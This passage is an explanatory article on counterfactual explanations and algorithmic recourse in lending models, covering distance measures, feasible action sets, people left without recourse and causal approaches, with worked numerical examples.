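# Minimal-change explanations: whether the smallest change that flips a model's decision is something a person can achieve, and whether it improves their case or games the model

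## What is a minimal-change explanation, and what is it for?

A minimal-change explanation, which researchers usually call a counterfactual explanation, states the smallest change to a person's recorded data that would have changed a model's decision about them. Lenders, employers and universities use statistical models to sort applicants, and people they turn down may want to know why and what to do about it. A minimal-change explanation is meant to answer both questions in one sentence. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The idea took its present form in 2017. Researchers have since built dozens of methods for generating these explanations, and have found many ways in which a true explanation can be poor advice.

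### One refused application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank holds a list of facts about her, which machine-learning researchers call features. To keep the arithmetic small, let there be only two: an annual income of £30,000 and existing debts of £10,000. The bank's model combines the features into a score, and here the rule is simple:

score = income − 2 × debt (both in thousands of pounds)

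Her score is 30 − 20 = 10. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 25, so it turns her down. If one plots every possible applicant on a graph, with income on one axis and debt on the other, the applicants who score exactly 25 form a straight line. That line is the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from no to yes. Real models use many more features and their boundaries curve, but the geometry is otherwise the same.

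The bank wants to know whether the applicant would repay. It cannot see this target, so it uses the model's score as a prediction. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses the difference between target and prediction to distinguish acceptance from improvement. Acceptance happens when the model's decision becomes favourable, while improvement happens when the target itself changes for the better, whatever the model's output. A minimal-change explanation concerns only acceptance, and its computation does not involve repayment.

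### The 2017 proposal

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell discussed the disputed question of whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They argued that a useful explanation need not describe a model's inner workings. Even the small neural network in one of their experiments had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of those would not help an applicant. The applicant could instead learn which facts outside the model the decision depended on, and what score they would have got if some of those facts had been different and everything else the same. Many such statements are true of any single refusal, and they considered the ideal one to be the one that changes the values as little as possible. They took this idea from philosophers who analyse "if" statements by asking what holds in the closest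 possible world where the "if" part is true.

To turn this into a calculation, write $x$ for the person's features, $x'$ for an altered version of them, $f$ for the model and $d$ for some measure of distance. The task is then to

minimise $d(x, x')$ over all $x'$, subject to $f(x')$ being a yes.

Wachter and colleagues solved a softer version in practice, in which $f$ gives a score and $y'$ is the score the person needs:

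$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalizes missing the wanted score, and the second penalizes straying from the real person's data. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the first matters relative to the second. One finds the best $x'$ for a given $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough. This form is attractive because the search can use the same methods that train a network, except that it adjusts the data and holds the weights fixed. Because the search can get stuck before reaching the best $x'$, Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points, and they noted that the different results could serve as alternative explanations.

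The loan example shows why $\lambda$ has to rise. Let $d$ be the squared straight-line distance, in thousands of pounds. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise adds £2,500 to the applicant's income and takes £5,000 off her debt. Her score is then 22.5, so she is refused again. The score rises to about 24.7 with $\lambda = 10$ and about 24.97 with $\lambda = 100$, but no finite $\lambda$ gets her to exactly 25. As $\lambda$ grows, the answer approaches an income of £33,000 and debts of £4,000. Anyone using this form therefore has to aim slightly past the threshold or accept a near miss. In their diabetes example, Wachter and colleagues asked for a risk score of 0.5 and got explanations that scored 0.51.

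Security researchers already knew this calculation from adversarial perturbations, which are small alterations to an input, often an image, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. With a suitable distance measure, finding one is the same search as finding a minimal-change explanation. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged the similarity and warned that the altered applicant should be someone who could exist, as well as someone close to the original, because altered images seem to fool classifiers by lying just outside the set of real images. The search also can't distinguish a change that makes the applicant a better risk from one that only changes her score.

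### How the measure of distance changes the answer

Which change counts as smallest depends on $d$. Below are three measures applied to the same applicant and model. The last row assumes that incomes typically vary by £12,000 across the bank's applicants and debts by £4,000.

| Measure of the change | Smallest change that gets a yes |
|---|---|
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance in pounds | Income up to £33,000 and debt down to £4,000 |
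| Sum of the changes in pounds | Debt down to £2,500, income unchanged |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by that feature's typical variation | Income up to £45,000, debt unchanged |

She needs 15 more points. A pound off her debt earns twice as many points as a pound added to her income, so if all pounds count equally, the smallest change is to pay off £7,500 of debt. If changes are measured against typical variation instead, £7,500 of debt is 1.875 units and £15,000 of income is only 1.25, so the smallest change is to raise her income. Each row is a correct answer to the question "what is the smallest change?"

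Wachter and colleagues recommended the measure in the last row as a sensible first choice. They took "typical variation" to be the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values for a feature and that feature's median. Extreme values barely affect it. Summing the changes without squaring them also tends to concentrate the change in a few features. In the table, the smallest change by this measure alters only one feature, while the smallest by the straight-line measure alters both.

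Their test on law school data shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. The model predicted first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT). One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Under plain Euclidean distance, the nearest record with an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the nearest record had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With their preferred measure, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

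Researchers still haven't agreed on which distance measure to use. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, minimality covers both proximity (how far the altered record lies from the real one) and sparsity (how few features differ), and the choice among the many distance measures significantly affects results. Distance is also an odd measure of effort. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) point out in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* that distance is usually the same in both directions, whereas spending £500 is easier than saving it. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, rejects using one cost function for everybody, arguing that only the person concerned knows how hard a change would be.

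When a language model makes the decision, people can ask it for the smallest change that would flip the decision instead of calculating it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this and found that, on an income dataset, the suggested changes were often too small. OpenAI's o3 did better than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B but still gave many answers that would not have flipped its decision. Newer models have replaced both and may well do better. An easy way to check is to give the model the altered record and see whether its decision changes.

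### Three aims for one sentence

Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a better result next time. Sometimes one sentence can do all three. If the bank tells our applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, she learns that income counted. She can contest the decision if she already earns that much and the bank's record is wrong, and otherwise she knows what income to aim for.

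However, the explanation can fail to lead her to an error. Suppose the bank has recorded her debts as £10,000 when she owes only £2,000. Her true score is 26, so the bank should have lent to her, but the sentence about income gives her no reason to check her debts. Wachter and colleagues presented helping people audit their data as a main use of their method. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, judge the method inefficient for finding errors of this kind, and this example supports their view.

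When a model discriminates, the explanation a person needs to contest a decision differs even more from the one they need to change it. For one Black student in the law school data, the explanation was that the predicted grade would be average if the student had an exam score of 33.5 and were white. The part about race is useless as advice, but it is the only part that matters as evidence for a complaint. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) makes the same point about age. Nobody can become younger to get a loan, so age has no place in advice, but age discrimination is a good reason to contest a decision. A method that searches only among changeable features will therefore miss the most serious grounds for complaint. An explanation that leaves out race also does not show that the model ignores race, as Wachter and colleagues warn, because one explanation reveals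 only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

Huang and Grote say the two aims conflict because someone contesting a past decision suspects that something went wrong, while someone trying to alter a future decision takes the model as given. They imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the second fact even though it is not the smallest change, since "smallest" depends on a contestable measure of similarity. That seems right, but it also means that someone who wants to contest a decision needs many explanations. The number grows quickly with the number of suspect features, and three features already give seven combinations to check.

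Of the three aims, minimal-change explanations serve understanding least well. Freiesleben and König doubt that they are the right tool for it at all, because each one reveals so little of the model. Wachter and colleagues partly agreed, calling theirs a minimal form of explanation that is insufficient where it matters how the system works. They recommended giving people several varied explanations at once.

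### From explanation to recourse

The aim of altering a decision grew into a research field of its own. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, observed that nobody in machine learning had formally studied what they called recourse: a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing things they can change. The word now also covers the advice itself. Their version of the problem looks like the 2017 one with two substitutions. A cost replaces the distance, and the search runs only over a set of actions open to that person:

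minimise cost$(a; x)$ over the feasible actions $a$, subject to $f(x + a)$ being a yes.

For linear models like the bank's, standard integer-programming software solves this problem exactly. If it finds no solution, it has proved that no permitted action would get the person approved, which the earlier search could not do. That person has no recourse. If solutions exist, the bank can send a list of them. In one invented example, a person refused credit could get approved by either cutting their credit cards from five to three or reducing a debt from 3,250 dollars to 1,000.

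Karimi and colleagues surveyed more than fifty methods and found that most still identified only a profile that would have got the loan, while few identified what the person could do to reach it. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods whose goals partly conflict: staying close to the person's current record, changing few features, recommending feasible changes, and remaining valid when the model or data changes.

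For the applicant, an explanation is valid if someone who follows its advice is approved when the bank assesses them again. Papers often use "valid" in a weaker sense, to mean that today's model approves the altered record. An explanation can meet the weaker standard and fail the stronger one even if the model never changes. For example, an income of £45,000 gets our applicant the loan only if her debt stays at £10,000; at £11,000 her score is 23, which is too low. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that no method can give every person an explanation made up only of new values and also guarantee that those values flip the decision whatever the person's other features are. "All else equal" is a condition of every such explanation, whether or not the bank's letter includes it.

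### Why the smallest change, and what it leaves open

It was sensible to look for the smallest change because it looks like the least work for the person. A short list of altered features also fits in a letter, a layperson can read it without knowing statistics, and the company reveals little about its model. The formula always returns the smallest change, although Wachter and colleagues did not think it was always the most helpful one. They mentioned that some features cannot change and that some changes are unlikely in the real world.

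Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her loan if she earned £45,000. She may have no way of earning another £15,000 a year. If she does, her debts may have grown or the bank may have replaced its model by the time she reapplies. If the bank does lend to her, she may be no more likely to repay than before. And if ten thousand other applicants received the same letter, their responses to it will be in the data the bank uses to build its next model.

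## Can a person make the smallest change?

The bank can calculate that its applicant would get the loan if she earned £15,000 more, but that figure only measures the difference between two rows of data. How hard it would be for her to earn the extra money depends on facts that are mostly missing from the data, such as whether her employer has a better-paid post to offer and how soon she needs the loan.

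Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identified four assumptions that must hold before the smallest change can serve as advice. The paper covers minimal-change explanations and the "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give people they refuse, since both select a few features and omit the rest.

### Four assumptions behind the advice

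The action that a feature change stands for has to be clear. Sometimes it is, as when a person reduces their lines of credit by closing a card or paying off a loan. "Increase your income" is vaguer, because a new job, a raise and longer hours affect the rest of the record differently. Suppose the bank's rule also gives our applicant two points for each year in her present job, she has been there four years, and the pass mark is 33. She is still 15 points short. If she moves to a job paying £45,000, she gains 15 points for income but loses eight for length of employment, so the bank refuses her again. If she stays for three years and her pay rises by £3,000 each year, she reaches exactly 33 on an income of £39,000. Timing also matters. Barocas and colleagues imagine a man who could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job six months longer. If the raise would take six months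 of gruelling work, he may as well wait, unless he needs the credit now.

The usual methods also use the training data to set the scale for comparing features, so two lenders can advise the same person differently for reasons unrelated to her circumstances. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. If both would approve an applicant who either earned $8,000 more or stayed in her job a year longer, the first would advise her to stay and the second to earn more. A fixed scale also doesn't account for where a person starts. In an example from Beretta, two people are told they need another $700 a month, which is a 9% raise for the one earning $8,000 and a 58% raise for the one earning $1,200.

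Advice about a loan treats each feature as if it mattered only to the loan. Someone who wants to move to an employer with better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their job just because a lender rewards long employment. Other goals can also make a change more attractive than the calculation suggests. Higher pay improves most of a person's life, so it may be worth pursuing even when some other change would get the loan more easily. The lender doesn't know about these goals, and Barocas and colleagues warn that finding out would mean prying.

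Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, for instance after a recession, so advice can go out of date while someone is still acting on it. A model is monotonic in a feature if moving that feature in the recommended direction never hurts. A non-monotonic model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so an applicant who stays on as advised can stay too long. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. A borrower who would accept only a cheap loan learns little from advice on qualifying for an expensive one, and may not realise which loan the advice was about.

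Software can enforce only part of this, namely the limits that are the same for everybody. Most of the technical work has started there.

### Writing down the possible actions

Ustun and colleagues require whoever runs the model to list the changes a person can make to each feature. This list is called the action set. Age is immutable, so its only entry is "no change". A doctorate is conditionally immutable because a person can gain one but can't lose it. The number of credit cards must be a whole number. A few features, such as marital status, can change, but a lender should not recommend changing them.

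Each changeable feature then gets a grid of permitted changes, each with a penalty. The solver picks one entry per feature, possibly "no change", so that the weighted changes add up to at least the missing points with the lowest total penalty. Because each feature adds to a linear model's score separately, the problem becomes a set of yes-or-no choices under linear constraints. In the experiments, the solver needed less than a tenth of a second per person.

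Even a sensible model can leave people with no permitted action that would change its decision. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts all bear on repayment, and the most accurate rule approves only people with a yes on all ten. If one of those facts is immutable, anyone with a no on it cannot get approved. Ustun and colleagues also point out that finding that people have recourse can mean little. If the action set puts no upper limit on income, nearly everyone technically has recourse, including people who would need to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

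They then looked at how ordinary modelling choices affect recourse. On records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained nine models that differed only in how heavily the training penalized the use of many features. The penalty hardly affected the error on new data. With a light penalty everyone had recourse, but as the penalty grew, more and more people had none. Among those who still had recourse, the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles at first (for example, overtaking a fifth of the population in recent payments), and this rose to 39 as the penalty increased. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a single feature, which recorded whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. Nobody can undo a past default, but if the lender asked instead whether the person had defaulted recently, waiting would be enough.

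Another experiment left everyone under 35 out of the training data, to imitate how US credit data under-represent young adults. The median young adult whom the resulting model refused had to move some feature by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 percentiles when the training data included young adults, even though both models approved the same share of applicants overall.

### People with no recourse at all

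The 2019 method mainly handles limits on one feature at a time, but many limits tie features together. Two more years of account history make a person two years older, and someone who retires has no working days in the week. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, built a method that handles linked limits and works with any model. If $x$ is the person's record and $A(x)$ the set of actions open to them, the reachable set is

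$$R_A(x) = \{x + a \mid a \in A(x)\},$$

that is, every record the person could end up with. An algorithm finds the smallest permitted action, stores the result, rules that action out and searches again until nothing remains. One then runs the model on every stored record. If it refuses them all, that is a proof that the person has no recourse. The search splits the features into groups that can vary independently, since otherwise the number of records would explode.

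Their small example shows how the most accurate model can produce this. A lender knows whether people have applied before and whether they are 60 or over, and both facts can only change from no to yes. Most people in three of the four possible groups repaid. Of the 42 repeat applicants aged 60 or over, 15 repaid and 27 did not, so the most accurate rule refuses that group and approves everyone else. People in that group can't become younger or first-time applicants, so each person's reachable set contains only their present record. A lender using this rule would never learn that it was turning away good borrowers, because lenders observe repayment only from the people they lend to.

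Kothari and colleagues applied the method to three public credit datasets, counting only limits that nobody could dispute. On home-equity credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company, 22.2% of the people a logistic regression refused had no recourse. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the figure was 31.3%. On the largest dataset the order reversed, with 15.6% for logistic regression and 0.2% for the random forest. So a lender has to test its own model. Testing can also help it choose between models. On the home-equity data, XGBoost, which also combines trees, was about as accurate as the random forest but left 22.3% without recourse.

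They also checked two existing tools, one from Ustun and colleagues and a popular generator called DiCE. Across datasets and models, between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused people got advice that broke at least one constraint. The violations were usually hard to see because they involved several features, so an applicant could spend months trying to follow the advice before discovering that it was impossible. When the researchers enforced only simple limits on the home-equity data, about 99% of those refused by the logistic regression appeared to have recourse.

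These shares are lower bounds, because people also face limits of their own. The method also needs features with a countable number of values, so the researchers sorted amounts such as income into bands. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) avoids this restriction by sampling possible actions and estimating, with statistical guarantees, how often the prediction changes. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) searches for regions of possible records where no one can change their prediction. This allows a lender to find people with no recourse before any of them has applied.

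### Reasons that lead nowhere

US lenders usually don't send minimal-change explanations. They send a short list of the features that counted most, often up to four, and commonly generate it with SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple model around the person's record and reads off its weights, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features as if they were players sharing a prize. Neither considers what the person can change. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, proposed ranking features by how often changing them would work:

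$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x+a) = \text{yes} \mid a \in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here $A_j(x)$ contains the actions on feature $j$ alone, along with any changes that necessarily follow. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve her with two loans or none but, oddly, not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor would always get her approved, so it scores 1. Age scores 0.

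They then compared the standard lists with what people could do. Each percentage in the table is a share of the people the model refused.

| Data and model | No recourse | One feature is enough | SHAP list has no feature that works alone | LIME list has no feature that works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 82.3% | 93.2% |
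| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 46.8% | 65.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 43.3% | 41.8% |

The failure is starkest in the German data, where nearly three quarters of the people whom the logistic regression refused could have been approved by changing one feature, but no SHAP list included such a feature. In the home-equity data, only 41.0% of those refused by the logistic regression could succeed with a single change, so no list could have given the other 59% a feature that worked alone. SHAP listed such a feature for 22.7% of those refused, a little over half of the people it could have helped in this way. A further 36.8% could succeed by changing two or more features together, and for some of them the listed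 features may have been part of the answer. Removing immutable features from the lists helped less than one might expect, since 70.3% of the SHAP lists still had nothing that worked alone.

The XGBoost row for home equity also shows 53.1% without recourse, whereas Kothari and colleagues found 22.3% with the same type of model on the same 5,842 records. Different training settings are a plausible reason, since Kothari and colleagues had observed that these settings can change the share a great deal with little effect on accuracy. None of these percentages are estimates for lending in general, because they come from three public datasets and from models that no bank uses.

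A person can't tell from a high score how large a change they need or in which direction. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that earning less would ever help someone in a real credit model. It did help some people when Cheon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on exact amounts instead of bands. One applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least $581. Another was using 99% of their available credit and would have been approved at 66% but refused at 55%. A lender can prevent such results by requiring monotonicity in training.

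### What one particular person can do, and at what cost

Limits that apply to everyone miss individual circumstances, such as those of a person who can't work more hours because she looks after a parent. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking people what they can change before generating any advice. People first sort the features into those they can and can't change, which gives hard constraints. They can also rank the changeable features or score how difficult each would be to change. These soft constraints become weights in the calculation of how difficult a change is overall.

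Restricting which features people could change made it much harder to find advice that worked. Simulated loan applicants could in principle change four things: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. An exhaustive search, limited to recommending realistic combinations of values, found a successful action for 95.9% of refused applicants when they could change all four. That fell to 79.6% with three, 53.9% with two and 22% with one. A faster method based on neural networks still got 83.6% of people approved when they could change one feature, but only about a quarter of the resulting profiles were at least as typical as the person's original one. The average size of the successful changes barely rose as the options narrowed, but that average excludes people for whom the search found nothing.

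Budde and colleagues drew the personal limits at random, so these figures show how such limits affect the calculation, but the share of real applicants with only one or two options is unknown. It may be high among the people who most need recourse, who often have the least money and time. Training the model to be less sensitive to features that people can't change could help some of them. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way to do this, but it depends on the model's owner to say which features those are, and an owner could misuse that choice to steer some groups towards harder changes.

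When several actions are open to a person, a method still has to rank them by effort. Ustun and colleagues used percentiles to do this. For lists meant for applicants, they measured each climb by the change in the logarithm of the share of people still ahead, so going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as six to seven times as hard as going from the 50th to the 55th. This accounts to some degree for differences in scale and starting point, but it treats the same climb in any two features as equally hard unless an expert says otherwise.

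The alternative is to ask people. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) collects judgements about which of two features is easier to change and fits the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning contests between pairs into a ranking. Each feature $f$ gets a strength $\beta_f$, and the probability that people find $f$ easier than $g$ is

$$\frac{e^{\beta_f}}{e^{\beta_f} + e^{\beta_g}}.$$

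The cost of changing $f$ is then $-\beta_f$. If three people in four say that savings are easier to change than income, income costs about 1.1 units more. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, note that nobody had seriously benchmarked the cost functions in common use. They tested these functions with four measures of whether the distances were meaningful. Methods based on Bradley-Terry did best, but only after language models supplied many more comparisons in place of people. The best cost function therefore partly reflects language models' judgments of what people find hard. In its basic form, it also gives each feature the same cost for everybody, so it assigns the same costs to Beretta's two earners.

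*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, says the field has not tested its premise that people prefer the smallest change, however it is measured. There is some evidence for judging the burden of a change person by person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied 41 people facing credit scenarios, and a model that accounted for what each person found acceptable predicted their preferred explanation 84% of the time.

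*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) goes furthest towards estimating each person's own cost function, meaning how hard they would find each change. The method shows a person two profiles that would be approved and asks which they would rather work towards. Each answer rules out some of the cost functions the person might have, and the method chooses the next question to rule out as many of the rest as possible. The lender then recommends an action that has a low cost under all the remaining functions. Two applicants with identical records could therefore get different advice, which a method based on distance alone can't provide.

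## What else changes when a person acts?

A person who earns more will usually save more, and may also spend more. Most methods for finding minimal-change explanations ignore this. They measure the size of a change as if a person could alter income, savings or debt without affecting the others. The linked limits that Kothari and colleagues imposed cover only changes that necessarily go together. Saving more after a raise is only a tendency, and predicting its effect requires a causal model.

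Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's main objection in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) to using minimal-change explanations as advice is that they identify a record that would be approved but not how a person can reach it. Using such an explanation as advice, they argue, assumes that changing the listed features will produce that record, which is generally false when those features influence others.

### A raise that brings savings with it

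In one example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank, so she scores 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. If she changed one number while the other stayed the same, she would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. The increase in savings is the smaller change when each change is divided by the range of that feature in the data.

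Now suppose that people looking to buy a home save 30% of their salary:

savings := 0.3 × salary + remainder

The remainder stands for everything else that affects a person's savings, such as thrift or an inheritance. The applicant's remainder is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her savings rise to $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and her score is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. She gets the loan with a $10,000 raise because each extra dollar of salary adds one point directly and another 1.5 points through savings.

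If she had followed the advice to earn $100,000, her savings would have reached $32,500 and her score 262,500. She would have got the loan, but her raise would have been two and a half times what she needed.

The $85,000 solution changes both features, so the resulting record is further from her present one than a record with $30,000 in savings is. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, it still takes her about half as much effort, because they count only the raise and assume the extra $3,000 of savings follows automatically. This slightly understates what she has to do, because she still has to put the money aside, even if out of habit, and the equation leaves out how long that takes.

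### Graphs, equations and interventions

The equation for savings comes from a structural causal model, a framework due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model has one equation for each feature:

$$X_i := f_i(\text{direct causes of } X_i,\ U_i)$$

Here $U_i$ is an unobserved factor, which Budde and colleagues describe as the variation that the known causes leave unexplained. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so one can't rearrange the equation to conclude that savings produce salary. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effects gives a causal graph. The graph shows which features influence which, and the equations add how strongly and in what form. Researchers usually assume that the arrows never form a loop. They also tend to assume that the unobserved factors are independent of one another, which rules out a hidden common cause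 of two features.

An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. In the causal model, this replaces the feature's equation with that value. The arrows into the feature are removed, but the arrows out of it remain, so the change still affects whatever depends on the feature. Intervening is different from observing. In the lender's data, people with larger savings tend to have larger salaries, but if the applicant borrows $5,000 from her family and deposits it, her salary stays the same.

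Deleting the equation does not suit every action. Setting her savings to a fixed value implies that she stops saving out of her salary, which would be bad advice. Karimi and colleagues also allow additive interventions, which keep the equation and add an amount to its result. Suppose she gets a $5,000 raise and now needs $29,000 in savings to qualify, $4,000 more than she has. The raise adds $1,500 to her savings, so she has to find another $2,500. If one models the same action as setting savings to $29,000, the whole $4,000 counts as her own effort. The right kind of intervention depends on the feature, and someone has to choose it before the search starts.

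The graph can also include features that nobody can set directly but that change when others do, such as a credit score. A method that treats features separately has to treat a credit score as either something a person can act on or something that never changes. If the model treats race as immutable, it also cannot permit changes to anything that influences race in the graph, such as birthplace. The framework pairs each action with one feature, so it handles poorly an action that changes several at once, such as taking a new job, which affects both income and length of employment. Karimi and colleagues left such cases for later work.

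### Searching for the cheapest action

Write $A$ for an intervention on one or more features, and $x^A$ for the person's record $x$ after the intervention and everything that follows from it. Causal recourse is then the solution to this problem:

minimise cost$(A; x)$ over the feasible interventions $A$, subject to $f(x^A)$ being a yes.

Causal recourse replaces the $x + a$ of Ustun and colleagues, which adds the action to the person's current features, with $x^A$, the features after the action and its downstream effects. The condition still concerns only the model's decision. Improvement-focused recourse adds the target, the real outcome the model predicts, to the causal graph and looks for actions that change it. Whether a feature causes the target or results from it matters for that search, and it matters again once the lender retrains its model.

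Computing $x^A$ takes three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the unobserved factors from the person's record. The applicant's savings are $2,500 more than 30% of her salary, so her remainder is $2,500.
2. Apply the action by replacing the equation for salary with "salary := 85,000". The equation for savings stays.
3. Recompute every feature, working from causes to effects, with the unobserved factors held at the values from step 1. Savings come to $28,000.

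When the unobserved factors are simply added on, as here, each feature that the person does not act on moves by the change in what its causes predict:

$$x_i^A = x_i + f_i(\text{causes after}) - f_i(\text{causes before})$$

For savings, this gives 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = 28,000. The method also works with other equations, as long as a person's unobserved factors can be worked out exactly from their record.

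### When acting on the explanation fails

Karimi and colleagues proved that someone who changes exactly the features in a minimal-change explanation will generally end up with the record it describes only if those features don't influence any others. Ending up with a different record can be harmless, as it was for the applicant whose higher salary took her well past the threshold, but it can also lead to a second refusal.

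Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a case where this happens. A lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 is half a unit short, so the explanation is that an income of 1.5 would have been enough. But spending rises with income:

spending := α × income + remainder

A raise of δ therefore widens the gap between income and spending by only (1 − α)δ, so she needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α). If she spends 80 pence of each extra pound, she needs 2.5 units, five times the raise in the explanation. If she gets only the raise in the explanation, the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.6 and the lender refuses her again. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough. She could instead cut her spending by 0.5, which would work because spending doesn't affect income in this model.

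The explanation was true with all else equal, and she could hold her spending at 0.5 while her income rises. But that takes restraint, which the calculation of the smallest change counted as no effort. Karimi and colleagues make the same point with a rice paddy. Moving it 100 metres uphill might cool it by 1°C, so a farmer who needs the altitude without the cooling would have to build a greenhouse.

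They also proved that the easiest causal action never takes more effort than acting on the nearest approved record, provided that the latter works. This is almost true by definition, because the causal search considers both. They measured the saving on German credit data with four features: gender, age, amount borrowed and repayment period. One refused applicant was 32 and wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The minimal-change advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which the equations predicted would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, acting on the minimal-change explanation took on average 39% more effort than causal recourse when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The researchers estimated the causal equations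 by linear regression and then treated them as true, so these figures show how much causal knowledge would help a lender that had it.

### What if nobody knows the equations?

Lenders have records of applicants, but the causal equations that produced those records are almost never known. Karimi and colleagues acknowledged this as the main limitation of causal recourse. They argued, however, that methods without a causal model also make causal assumptions, either that features do not influence one another or that holding them constant takes no effort. This is a fair answer to the view that leaving causes out is the cautious choice, but the equations are still unknown.

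A second paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020), showed that if the features a person acts on influence others, recourse cannot in general be guaranteed without knowing the true causal equations. No amount or kind of data can replace that knowledge. The proof uses two causal models that would produce identical data but predict different results for the same person.

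Plečko and colleagues have a simpler pair of this sort. Let X be 1 for people who have taken, say, a training course and 0 for others. Let W be a test score, with approval at 1 or more, and let U be an unobserved factor that follows a bell curve centred on zero. In the first model, W is X + U. In the second, W is U for people without the course and 1 − U for people with it. Someone without the course who scores 0.5 has a U of 0.5 in either model. If they take the course, they will score 1.5 and be approved under the first model, but will still score 0.5 under the second. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the scores of people who took the course have the same distribution in both models, so observed scores can't distinguish them. A randomized trial can't either, because no participant is observed both with and without the course.

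The second model looks strange because in it, people who do well without the course do badly with it. But preferring the first model requires an assumption about how personal factors carry over, and ordinary data cannot test that assumption. Keeping the applicant's $2,500 remainder the same after her raise relied on the same assumption.

### Settling for a high probability

In the second paper, Karimi and colleagues gave up the guarantee and looked for actions that probably work. They proposed two ways to find them, both of which need the causal graph but not the equations.

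One keeps the focus on the individual. It assumes that each unobserved factor is added on and follows a bell curve, and then considers a whole range of equations that fit the data, weighted by how plausible each is. The outcome of an action becomes a distribution over possible records. If $f$ is the model's score between 0 and 1, with approval at 0.5, an action qualifies when

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x^A)] \ \ge\ 0.5 + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{SD}[f(x^A)]$$

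so the average score has to clear the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. A larger $\gamma$ means safer and usually more expensive advice.

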